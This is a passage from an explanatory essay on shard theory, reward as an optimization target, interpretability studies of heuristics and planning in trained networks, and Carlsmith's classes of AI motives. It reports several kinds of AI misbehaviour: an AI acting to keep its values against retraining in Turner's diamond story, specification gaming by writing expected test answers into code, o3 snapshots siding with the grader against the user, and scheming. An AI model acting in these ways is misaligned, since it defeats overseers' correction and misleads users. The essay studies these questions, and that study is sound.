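If the gate is closed, g_i(s) is 0 and the vote doesn't change. A sip of juice therefore raises the vote for reaching in a heuristic that responds to pouches, but not in one that responds to bathwater. The last factor makes habits grow fastest while the action is still unlikely. For the same advantage, the update is nine times as large when the baby reaches 10% of the time as when she reaches 90% of the time.

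The rule updates every active heuristic, whether or not it had anything to do with the reward. If the kitchen has yellow walls, a heuristic that responds to yellow walls gets the same push towards reaching as the one that responds to pouches. The two get different updates only when the baby finds juice in other rooms, or reaches for something in the kitchen and gets no juice. Real networks are more complicated than this model. Training also changes the gates, and many heuristics share the same weights, so learning in one situation spreads to others.

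The baby can't yet do anything about juice that is behind her. But she is also building a world model by learning to predict her surroundings, and this internal picture includes objects out of sight. One day she happens to turn round when the model represents a pouch behind her. She sees it, the old reflex moves her arm, and she drinks. The reward strengthens turning round when there is juice behind her. Habits that use the model get juice more often, so they become stronger. Eventually she moves because the model predicts that moving will bring juice into view, which is a simple form of planning. The juice shard is now a family of computations with a shared history, ranging from the grabbing reflex to a search through possible plans. Its votes used to depend on what a pouch looks like, but now depend largely on whether an action is likely to lead to juice.

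Other rewards build other shards, such as one for the company of friendly adults. A baby who turns to the juice, then to an adult, then back to the juice gets neither, so Pope and Turner expect learning to discourage dithering and produce some way of settling on one plan. They describe this as bidding, in which the juice shard raises the chances of plans that lead to juice, and other shards raise or lower the chances of the same plans. They estimate that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is, and they do not mean that shards are little people with their own pictures of the world.

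The juice shard favours plans that lead to juice, which are not always plans that lead to reward. When the baby turned round, the computations behind the movement involved the pouch but not her brain's reward circuit. Suppose that years later someone offers to put a wire in her brain that stimulates the circuit directly. She can predict that she would drink less juice afterwards, so the juice shard makes her less likely to accept.

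### Reward is not the optimization target

Turner applied the same reasoning to AI in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. Turner argues that nothing in the training procedure guarantees that sufficiently capable reinforcement learning agents will become reward optimizers, although many researchers expected them to.

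Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press updates the robot's network while it is processing the trash, the can and the robot's arm, so the updates build circuits such as "if the trash detector is active near the centre of view, run the grabbing movement". Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. It could seize the button and press it, but the circuits that drive its decisions concern trash. If it can plan, it can also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button again, and that it would then put less trash in the can. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something any agent would enjoy.

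Turner argues that selecting for policies that get a lot of reward need not produce policies that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes with reward. If the agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching red objects exactly as much as it favours getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but it produced people who use contraception. Selection therefore need not produce reward optimizers, though they could still be common. How common they are depends partly on which computations form first, and in 2022 Turner assumed that an AI would form circuits about things like trash well before it formed any about reward.

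He also had to deal with textbook theorems that prove some algorithms will find the policy with the highest possible reward. In value iteration, for example, a table stores an estimate of how good each state is, and each update passes value back from a state to the states that lead to it. If taking cocaine on the other side of the world brings enormous reward, the value eventually spreads back to the agent's living room, and the agent leaves to get the cocaine. But this requires the algorithm to take account of every state and action. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. A sensible agent can also avoid trying cocaine because it can predict what would happen.

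The essay's scope is narrower than its title suggests. Turner later added a note limiting it to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from reward without learning to predict what actions will lead to. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response, cites an objection by the essayist Gwern that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of algorithms. Gwern has a good case for systems that learn to predict reward and then search for the plan with the highest predicted reward, since these aim at reward, or at least at their own estimate of it. Awkwardly for his argument, Turner himself thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry.

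In November 2022 he also weakened his account of what an update does. The original essay held that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, and he replaced this with the claim that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The formula for w_i(a) shows why the correction was needed, since an update pushes every heuristic with an open gate towards the rewarded action, including one that had been voting against it.

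### What the theory predicts

If values grow out of past reward, a person should have many of them, each strongest in situations like the ones where it formed. Pope and Turner use this to explain some common inconsistencies. Most people would ruin a good pair of shoes to save a child drowning nearby, but few would give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. On Pope and Turner's account, people mostly earned the rewards for helping children face to face, so seeing a child activates the shard for helping children more strongly than reading about one does. Some shoppers take a longer route to avoid the sweets aisle. Someone with a single stable ranking of sweets, health and time would have no reason to do this, because they could walk down the aisle and choose whether to buy any. The detour makes sense if seeing sweets activates a shard that conflicts with the shopper's longer-term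 plans.

Shard theory doesn't always explain behavior so easily. Many people prefer $500 today to $505 tomorrow, but prefer $505 in 366 days to $500 in 365. Pope and Turner suggest that immediate and distant opportunities activate different shards, but admit they have no satisfying explanation for why. They also found a pigeon experiment whose results seem to conflict with their explanation of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because of what one has already put into it.

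Proponents of shard theory illustrate what it rules out with an invented claim that tall sunflowers make people timid. No history of reward would produce a shard like that, so the theory implies that the claim is false. But someone could still explain the timidity by saying that sunflowers resemble peaceful places where people were once rewarded for being agreeable. Nobody has a complete record of a person's rewards, so it is too easy to invent a suitable history afterwards. Trained networks offer a much better test, because developers can record every reward and repeat the training with different ones. *Shard Theory*, an overview by David Udell, describes the aim of the research as explaining the systematic relationships between an agent's reward schedule and the values it learns.

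Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who appraised the theory in December 2022, thinks it will be hard to turn such relationships into a recipe. He trained four small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, with the same data and settings but different random starting weights. Such networks solve the problem by combining waves of a few frequencies. Three of the networks used four main frequencies and the other used three, and the frequencies differed between networks. If chance affects how a network does arithmetic, it could also affect which values a network learns from a given schedule of rewards. This is only a hint, however, because differences in how networks add may matter much less than differences in what they aim for.

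People often use "shard theory" to mean three separate claims at once: that an agent's early habits are contextual, that its values remain plural once it matures, and that human learning is a good guide to AI. One can accept any of these claims and reject the others.

### Early habits and the missing definition

The claim that early habits are contextual has the most support. It follows from the update rule in simple cases, and it fits Bouton's finding that moving a rat to a new place can undo its habit.

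The main complaint about shard theory is that nobody has said exactly what a shard is. Chan wrote that he would not know how to identify one in a neural network, or even in himself. This makes it hard to say what the theory adds to the observation that networks respond differently to different inputs. For example, AlphaGo's value network, which estimates who is winning, gives different estimates for different positions, and this is predictable without the concept of a shard. The gated-vote model doesn't solve the problem by itself, since it fits almost any policy.

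The claim could be made testable by requiring that shards be separable. Researchers should then be able to find the computation behind one contextual influence and weaken it, changing what the agent does in the matching situations while leaving the rest of its behaviour mostly unchanged. Chan recommended looking for shards in small game-playing agents, and Turner and colleagues later looked inside a network that solves mazes. Turner has since said that he got stuck and burned out before the theory got past its introductory stage, partly because further theorizing seemed less important when he had not yet confirmed his basic suspicions about real systems.

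### The diamond proposal

Someone can accept that habits begin as contextual and still expect a capable agent to end up with something much simpler. Turner's best-known application of the theory ends with such an agent. He described how one might train an AI that reliably makes a lot of diamonds, which stand in for human values because they are easier to define.

In his story, developers start with a network that has learned about the world from large amounts of data and from imitating people. They reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching other objects put in the diamond's place, so that it does not just learn to like shiny things. Then they give it harder and harder tasks, such as chess and real mazes, always with a diamond at the end. It also learns other values, such as winning games and gaining power, but its diamond shard gets stronger with every task. When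 the AI becomes able to think about its own training, it sees that losing its interest in diamonds would mean fewer diamonds, so it takes steps to keep that interest. Finally, its shards settle into one consistent set of aims in which diamonds matter a lot.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He argues that a robot trained only to approach diamonds would never learn to think. Developers would also have to give it tasks that reward understanding the world and using memory well, which would create internal goals that have little to do with diamonds. Even the goals that did concern diamonds might be for things that glitter, or for being near diamonds, regardless of how many exist. When the AI began to reflect on these goals, it would have to resolve the conflicts between them. Soares compares this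 to someone who enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is much more noticeable than the unease, but we can't infer from that which will survive if the person thinks it over.

Turner answered that his curriculum does include tasks that require thought, and that he expected the AI to have other goals as well. He argued that an interest in glittering things is compatible with an interest in diamonds, and that an AI with a strong diamond shard would reject any plan for resolving its conflicts that left out diamonds. He also thought the strength of an urge is some evidence that a person will endorse it on reflection. He thought a shard is most at risk when it directly opposes other powerful shards, as an urge to mock people opposes kindness. He still called the problem a legitimate and unresolved worry, and he agreed that making an AI care only about diamonds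 would probably be extremely hard.

Turner's reply works only if the diamond shard is already strong, and connected to the AI's planning, when reflection begins. Another participant doubted the connection. He has an urge to eat ice cream when he sees it, but he doesn't think eating it is valuable in itself, and he treats the urge as a quirk to plan around. Safety training might give an AI urges like that. Soares's objection is therefore strongest against the idea that developers can predict an agent's eventual values from its rewards. It doesn't show that the values will reduce to one, and Turner doesn't claim that they will stay separate. Whether reflection or consistency would force shards to merge depends on further arguments about rational choice that neither of them settled in this exchange.

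### What the brain has built in

In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope explained why he uses people as a guide to AI. He said that a camera copies a painting's colours more exactly than another painter would, but the painter also reproduces things nobody thought to measure, such as the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. Human values probably have important features that nobody has noticed, so he would rather copy the process that produces those values. He thinks AI training is already similar to that process, because both brains and language models learn mostly by prediction, with a little reinforcement learning to direct the result.

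Copying the process requires knowing what goes into it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two parts. A learning subsystem starts out more or less untrained, like a new neural network. A mostly hardwired steering subsystem supplies the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape what the learning subsystem learns. This view overlaps with shard theory. When Chan presented the two as rivals, Byrnes replied that he more or less agreed that only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions are inborn. For example, he thinks the wrinkled face and the feeling of disgust are innate, but people learn the concept of disgust and most of what triggers it.

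But the juice story does not explain everything that inborn machinery can do. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes discusses an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge on rats that had never been short of salt. The rats learned that a signal came before a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, which they hated, so they turned away from the signal. When the researchers then deprived them of salt, the rats went eagerly to the signal before tasting the water again, so no past reward could have taught them to want it.

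The same post describes an experiment that supports the opposite conclusion. Rats could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food pellets. Thirsty rats favoured the lever only if they had previously had sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes concludes that these rats had to learn from experience that sugar water is especially satisfying when they are thirsty, while the salt rats already acted as if they knew the equivalent about salt. Shard theory explains the thirsty rats' behaviour well, but the salt rats' behaviour is evidence against any version of the theory in which all values come from past reward and prediction.

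The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that the theory neglects genetics. In twin studies, genes account for about half of the variation in personality between people, and political attitudes are partly heritable too. Shard theorists reply that genes can affect values without specifying them. Mathematical ability, for example, is heritable even though there is probably no inborn circuit for algebra, perhaps because genes affect how quickly a brain region learns. This is a fair answer to the twin studies, which show that genes make a difference but not how, though it is less convincing as an answer to the evidence from the salt rats.

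For AI, the dispute affects the hope of copying human values more than it affects the theory of learning. A neural network could learn contextual habits from reward even if people learn theirs some other way. Developers also choose an AI's rewards, so they can try to choose ones that encourage kindness. But they can't copy the human rewards, because no one has written them down. People who lack ordinary sympathy often grow up in the same families and schools as people who have it, which suggests that a good upbringing is not enough without the right inborn rewards.

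### Models that have already read about reward

The baby's first habit was a crude reflex because she had nothing better for reward to strengthen. By the time reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned from pretraining on text how to continue arguments, write code, make plans and imitate many kinds of people, so its first reward may strengthen a whole strategy. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner acknowledged that pretraining changes the starting point in a way he had not yet tried to analyse.

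Pope saw pretraining as making AI more like the brain, but AI and brains don't learn in the same order. A child learns from both prediction and reward throughout life, so her picture of the world and her values develop together. Most language models do nearly all of their predictive learning before training on rewards. Pope pointed to experiments that bring human preferences into pretraining as a step towards combining the two, as the brain does.

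The different starting point also affects how far a habit spreads. In the experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss, training on insecure code affected behavior well beyond code. From the juice story, one would expect only a habit of writing insecure code, active mainly when someone asks for code. If Marks and colleagues are right that the updates strengthened a type of character learned from text, that character could still count as a shard, but it would be active in a far wider range of situations than those in which training strengthened it.

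Pretraining most weakens Turner's argument about timing. He had expected computations about reward to form only after other computations controlled the agent's behaviour, but a language model learns about reward during pretraining, before it receives any. Turner withdrew the argument after reconsidering his essay in light of the models of 2025, and wrote that he had not understood language models well enough when he made it. He now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a model trained on text saying that clever AIs always pursue reward may act that way. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a model prioritize reward.

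He still maintains that reward is not an agent's goal by definition, and predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer on its own. He distinguishes reward optimization from specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, for example by writing the expected test answers into its code. Recent models do this often, but that doesn't show that the score is their goal. His prediction would fail if a model, without special training or instructions, chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tried to interfere with the reward signal.

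The later snapshots of o3 that Højmark and colleagues found siding with the grader fall between these two kinds of behaviour. None of them had to tamper with a reward signal or give up on the task to do so, so they do not contradict Turner's prediction. But his standard for a counterexample is demanding. A model could consistently side with its grader against its user without meeting that standard, and still be a serious problem for the user.

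The idea that reward strengthens contextual patterns has outlasted most of the original theory's details. The behavioral selection model of December 2025 includes such patterns as one possible outcome of training. On this view, a language model could have a habit of skipping difficult tests, a tendency to please graders and a real interest in solving the problem, all strengthened by the same rewards.

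## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers have found both heuristics and plans inside trained networks, sometimes in the same network. Their results bear on three separate questions: whether a skill consists of many heuristics, whether the network plans, and whether its aims are unified. These questions are easy to confuse if one imagines a single scale running from a bundle of heuristics to a planner with one goal.

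Most of the studies use probes to read information out of a network's activity. A probe can show that the activity contains the position of a box, for example, but not that the network uses that information. So researchers also silence a component, or give it the activity it had on a different input, and check whether the behaviour changes as they predicted.

### Arithmetic by overlapping rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models don't subtract by working through the digits from right to left and borrowing where necessary. They studied four open models, including two sizes of Llama 3, which had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any working.

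To find the components responsible for arithmetic, researchers ran a model on one problem while replacing a single component's activity with its activity on another problem, then measured how far the answer shifted. In the smaller Llama 3, the components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it got right. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons in that layer, were enough. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as an even first number. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range.

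These neurons work much like the heuristics in the gated-vote model. A neuron's activity is the gate, and its fixed output weights are the votes. Suppose one neuron votes for answers from 150 to 180, another for answers from 140 to 160, and a third for answers ending in 8. Only 158 gets all three votes, so the network outputs 158, although no single neuron computed that answer.

Nikankin and colleagues could sort 91% of the important neurons into types like these. When they silenced every neuron of one type, accuracy on the problems that matched the type fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall further, partly because several types of rule contribute to each answer. The problems the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage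 of rules. However, the neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published snapshots from its training, the same kind of rules produced most of the correct answers from the earliest snapshot that could do arithmetic well onward, so they did not replace an earlier method or give way to a tidier one. Silencing 25 well-chosen neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero in every snapshot.

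The researchers chose the categories themselves, so they may have missed patterns that people don't find natural. The models also read each number up to some limit (1,000 in the smaller Llama 3) as a single token, which hides the digits that the school method relies on. A model that reads digits one at a time might learn a different method.

### Othello boards and planetary orbits

Another early example is the board game Othello. Researchers trained a network on game transcripts to predict legal moves, then found they could read the state of the board from its activity. This looked like evidence of a coherent internal model of the game. In 2024, however, another group concluded that the network relied on many separate local rules. Nikankin and colleagues point out that heuristics are good enough for this task. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces, so a rule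 that checks one line of squares can often determine whether a move is legal. Heuristics are more surprising in arithmetic because no simple pattern covers every sum.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested such networks by giving them new tasks. A network that has learned how some part of the world works should generalise from a few examples in a way consistent with that knowledge. When they trained Othello networks further to reconstruct the board, the boards were often wrong. Yet the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one, which suggests that the networks tracked only as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move. In another test, the researchers labelled boards 0 or 1 at random and checked whether a network gave the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. A transformer,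 the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 out of 1 after training on Othello games, compared with 0.71 for one without that training.

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Its force predictions were poor even for our own solar system. For each of five samples of solar systems, they had a program search for the formula that best fit the network's force predictions. The program found five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force depended on a cosine of a cosine of one mass and not on distance at all. A comparison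 model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time. The researchers concluded that the network had acquired piecemeal heuristics.

A 2026 reply, *From Kepler to Newton* by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, complicates this conclusion. It points out that Vafa's network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Even after training, the network's representations of the tokens gave only a rough map of space, so it had little chance of learning a law that depends on distance.

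Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on plain numerical coordinates, and added noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to handle their own small errors. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With the last 100, a probe could recover the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of 0.998 (1 would be perfect), but the force with only about 0.9. With the last two, the probe recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of 0.999 for the force. The ellipse-fitting network made better predictions.

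Vafa's experiment shows that the network had not learned Newton's law, but it is weaker evidence that the network predicted orbits with a patchwork of rules. A network could predict every orbit in the data by fitting an ellipse to all the past positions, which is a single compact method that doesn't need Newton's law. If such a network were used to predict forces, it might well produce a different formula for each sample.

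### Plans in networks trained without search

Some game-playing programs plan because their designers gave them a simulator and a search procedure. Other networks learn only from reward, and it was unclear whether these could learn to plan at all. According to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), Jenner and colleagues found early evidence in 2024 that the network of the chess program Leela looks ahead to future moves, but they did not investigate whether it plans more generally.

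Bush and colleagues studied Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Earlier, in 2019, Guez and colleagues built a network for this game that processes the board several times before each move. It solved more levels when it had extra time to compute, as a planner would, but a complicated set of heuristics might have produced the same result.

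Bush and colleagues trained such a network and used probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. These predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets as the network kept processing. Sometimes the network started on a short route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes became better predictions of what it would eventually do.

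The researchers also altered the agent's plans. In specially designed levels, the agent normally took a short route over a long one. The researchers added activity that stood for "never" to the squares on the short route, and activity for the right direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent then walked the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, and pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size produced the long walk about 30% of the time and the long push at most 32%. The network was therefore using these representations to choose its moves.

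*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a similar network builds its plans. The network contains grids of activity, called channels, that correspond to the board. In one channel, for example, high activity at a square means that a box there will go right. The network extends the plan using kernels, small blocks of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. One kernel acts roughly like the rule "if a box will go right from this square, it will also go right from the next one". Others extend the plan backwards from a target or around a corner. The kernels for turning are weaker, so a route tends to go straight until something stops it. Walls create negative activity, which the kernels carry back along a blocked route until the route is erased. If two routes start from the same box, the channels for different directions suppress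 each other until the stronger one dominates.

The network holds these routes in 59 channels. When the researchers erased what those channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved dropped by 58%. Erasing the stored activity of the 37 other channels reduced it by about 10%, while doing the same to 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41%. The researchers also strengthened the kernels by a factor of 1.4 to help the network hold longer routes together. The network then solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

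This network plans by using heuristics. Each kernel responds only to a few neighbouring squares, and many kernels together produce the route. Finding local rules in a network is therefore no evidence against planning, since a large enough set of them can carry out a search.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself searches for actions that do well by some internal standard. They identify this standard with the strength of activity in the route channels, which decides between competing routes. This standard differs from the reward. Training subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the strength of a route does not reflect its length, so those channels contain no stored preference for short routes. The network usually takes the shorter route because that one connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer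 of two routes.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that when the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse, it selects the rhyming word before writing the line leading up to it. Taufeeque and colleagues note that each explanation produced by the method behind this work holds only for the prompt examined. The kernels in the Sokoban network, by contrast, work the same way in every level. The rhyming result shows that a language model can prepare for something several words ahead, but not how much of its other behaviour works this way.

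Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for planning over much longer periods. They built ForageWorld, a simulated 96-by-96-square landscape, and let the agent see only a small window of it. The agent has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, avoid predators, and sleep. Its reward is highest when its health, food, water and energy are all above half. The cows in one place temporarily run out, so the agent has to move on and come back later.

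The trained agents first explored in widening loops around their starting point, then went directly back to feeding places they had found. Every landscape was new and the researchers had frozen the weights, so the agents must have remembered these places in their network's ongoing activity. A version of the network without this kind of memory did much worse. When choosing between known feeding places, the agents preferred those where they had eaten less often, and were indifferent to how close the water was.

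These results show memory and selective choice, but they are weaker evidence of planning than the altered routes in Sokoban. A hungry agent could be drawn to a remembered place without comparing different futures. In some experiments, the researchers also trained the network to output its position, and agents without this training did worse in large landscapes.

### From plans to aims

None of these results shows how many aims a network has. The Sokoban network's plans all serve one purpose, but its training rewarded only one. If researchers had also rewarded it for pushing boxes into corners whenever the floor was blue, the same kernels could have built those routes too. The network would plan in every level without one unified aim. Heuristics don't imply several aims either, since the arithmetic neurons all contribute to the same answer. A model that prepares a rhyme has something like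 an aim for that line of verse, but that aim may have no connection with what the model does when it writes code.

Researchers can study a network's aims directly by separating two things that always went together in training and seeing which one the network pursues. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the maze study that Alex Turner supervised, did this with a network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese. The cheese was always near the top right-hand corner during training. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

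The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be 71% accurate. Predictions based on three distances in the maze were 82% accurate. One of these distances, the straight line from the fork to the cheese, helped predict the outcome even after accounting for the number of steps needed to walk there. An agent that weighed the value of cheese against the length of the walk would ignore straight-line distance, because cheese just behind a wall can be a long walk away. The result fits shard theory's prediction of a contextual attraction, which becomes stronger when cheese appears nearby.

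About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced these channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. Activity from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in only 11%. They could often draw the network to a chosen spot by raising one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of processing, though this worked less well for spots far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of these changes, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

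The researchers could also adjust the network's attraction to the cheese and to the corner separately. They recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, and subtracting the difference made it less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar pattern for the corner made it more likely to go there, and both changes worked at the same time. Roughly this kind of separability would make shards testable, but the evidence has gaps. Subtracting the cheese pattern often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may have changed what the network detected rather than how strongly cheese attracted it. Adding the cheese pattern did not make the network pursue cheese more, and subtracting the corner pattern did not make it avoid the corner.

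### How earlier training shapes later aims

Mini and colleagues focused on one trained network. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how the objects an agent pursues depend on its whole training history. They trained 12 agents in small mazes, each to reach one object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of each agent to reach a second object, which gave 96 more agents. They tested all 108 in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

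Some features had much more influence than others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Attraction to a feature learned in the first stage of training persisted after the second stage, even when the second object lacked that feature. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent became more attracted to it and learned less about what was new in the second object.

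Brown and Young explain much of this with a simple model, which they fitted to these agents and 190 others that had trained with distracting objects in the maze. In the model, an object's value V is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal g raises V(g) until it reaches a fixed level L. If there are no distracting objects, the value of any object x changes by

change in V(x) = (L − V(g)) × k(x, g) / k(g, g)

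where k measures how similar the network treats two objects as being, with more weight on the more noticeable features. Their fitted numbers imply that an agent trained on red crosses attaches about 67% of the new value to the cross shape and 33% to red. For red diamonds, the colour gets 56%.

The formula also shows how an early goal can block a later one. The fitted value of L is about 1.43. If an agent starts with all values at zero and learns to reach red crosses, the cross shape alone becomes worth about 0.97. A black cross is then already worth 0.99, because black has gained a little too. Further training on black crosses can add only about 0.45, so the agent learns less than a third as much about black as it would have by starting with black crosses.

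The model had an average prediction error of 0.15, compared with 0.37 for guessing that all outcomes were equally likely. A version that considered only the last stage of training did worse, at 0.20. A version that used both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so in these experiments what an agent had trained on mattered much more than the order. Brown and Young used one type of network, one kind of task and a single training run for each agent, and they did not look inside the networks. The preference for shapes in particular may not carry over to other kinds of network.

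The agents' preferences were also fairly consistent. For each agent, object scores based on some of the pairs correctly predicted its preferences in the remaining pairs 90% of the time, excluding near-ties. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents had never had to choose between most of these objects.

Simple attractions can produce a consistent ranking, so such a ranking does not show that an agent has a single goal. Suppose a cross adds 3 to an agent's tendency to approach an object and red adds 1. The agent will rank red crosses above blue crosses, and blue crosses above red rings, in every pairing. Brown and Young's results fit this explanation well. Adding up feature values improved on guessing by 88% as much as giving each agent a separate score for every object.

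The scores also average over 100 mazes for each pair, which can hide the effect of context. On a similar measure, the network that Mini and colleagues studied has a stable 71 to 29 preference for cheese over the corner, even though its choice in a given maze depends partly on how close the cheese looks.

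## Why such policies fit no class of motives

The maze-solving network would be hard to classify by its motives, because it heads for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others. Researchers face a similar difficulty when they ask whether a language model is a schemer, a reward-seeker or something else. If the model's behaviour comes from many contextual heuristics, there is an argument that it is none of these:

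- Carlsmith defines each of his classes by what a model aims at and why.
- A model can have such an aim only if the aim persists from one situation to the next and guides the model's choice of means.
- A bundle of heuristics has no aim like that.
- Therefore, a bundle of heuristics belongs to none of the classes.

The classes are defined by what a model wants and why. A schemer and a reward-on-the-episode seeker can behave identically throughout training and differ only in why they want a high score, while a training saint and a misgeneralized non-training-gamer differ in what they want. Carlsmith's definition requires a model to pursue a goal even in the class of misgeneralized models, which may look broad enough to include anything. Defining a bundle's goal as doing whatever its habits make it do is the trivial utility function again, and it predicts nothing that a list of the habits wouldn't.

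The aim has to persist because the classes are meant for predicting behaviour in new situations. We can predict that the training saint will go for the coins and the misgeneralized model for the cupcakes only if each still wants what it wanted in training. If a model's attraction to gold disappeared whenever the walls changed colour, calling it a gold-seeker would lead to wrong predictions in new situations, where developers most need accurate ones.

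A bundle has no such aim by definition, but it is uncertain how closely real networks resemble bundles. Finding heuristics inside a network isn't enough to tell, as the Sokoban network's kernels showed. A network fits none of the classes only if its heuristics together don't make it pursue anything across situations.

### Clean and messy goals

In the section *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* of his report, Carlsmith describes a picture of the mind that discussions of AI motives often assume. In this picture, an AI has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot, using its knowledge of the world and its ability to reason about means and ends. The planning robot, with its replaceable goal, works this way. Training could turn such an AI from a training saint into a schemer by changing only the contents of the slot.

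Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness. In messy goal-directedness, the pursuit of goals emerges from a mix of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations activate, and it is hard to say where a goal ends and a skill or belief begins. He considers this a matter of degree and places humans somewhere in the middle. People can often do an unfamiliar task decently on the first try, which takes general reasoning about means and ends. But an experienced bond trader relies on instincts that would fail in cryptocurrency markets, and will often do better in bonds than someone who reasons through every trade. Since every mind has limited resources and experiences a limited range of environments, Carlsmith thinks that even somewhat superhuman AIs will plausibly remain messy to some extent.

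In his example, two equally intelligent and fit people apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares deeply about animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred is indifferent to animals and loves the work itself. If goals were separate from skills, Bob could do the job as well as Fred by treating it as a means to an end. But he would probably handle the animals more gently and be slowed down by horror and disgust. His compassion affects what he notices and how he moves as well as what he wants, so nobody could replace his goal with Fred's and leave the rest of him unchanged.

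A messy system can still have goals, as Bob does, so messiness alone does not put a model outside the classes. But messiness makes the classes harder to apply. People who compare a schemer with a training saint usually assume that the two have the same abilities and use them for different ends. Carlsmith also assumes that a model will behave competently in new situations, in ways that its supposed goal predicts. A messy model may do so only in some situations.

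He recognizes that this could undermine his own taxonomy. When a model scores well and seems goal-directed in training, he says, people should also ask whether the taxonomy's assumptions are so narrow that none of its classes fits even roughly. Confusion about goal-directedness is among his top candidates for ways that thinking about AI alignment might be substantially misguided. He also imagines someone who won't attribute any goal to a model and says only that it is a policy that gets high reward on its training data. Calling such a model a schemer goes much further, because that is a claim about what calculations led to the behaviour.

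Carlsmith answers that his taxonomy applies only if training produces goal-directed models, since he set that question aside to ask which goals they would have. This is a fair defence, so the argument about bundles limits which models his conclusions cover but doesn't refute them. However, as Carlsmith acknowledges, the two questions may not be fully separate, because the classes may require different degrees of goal-directedness. A model might be goal-directed enough to be a training saint but not enough to be a schemer, so anyone who assumes "goal-directedness" has to specify how much.

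### A model that includes kludges

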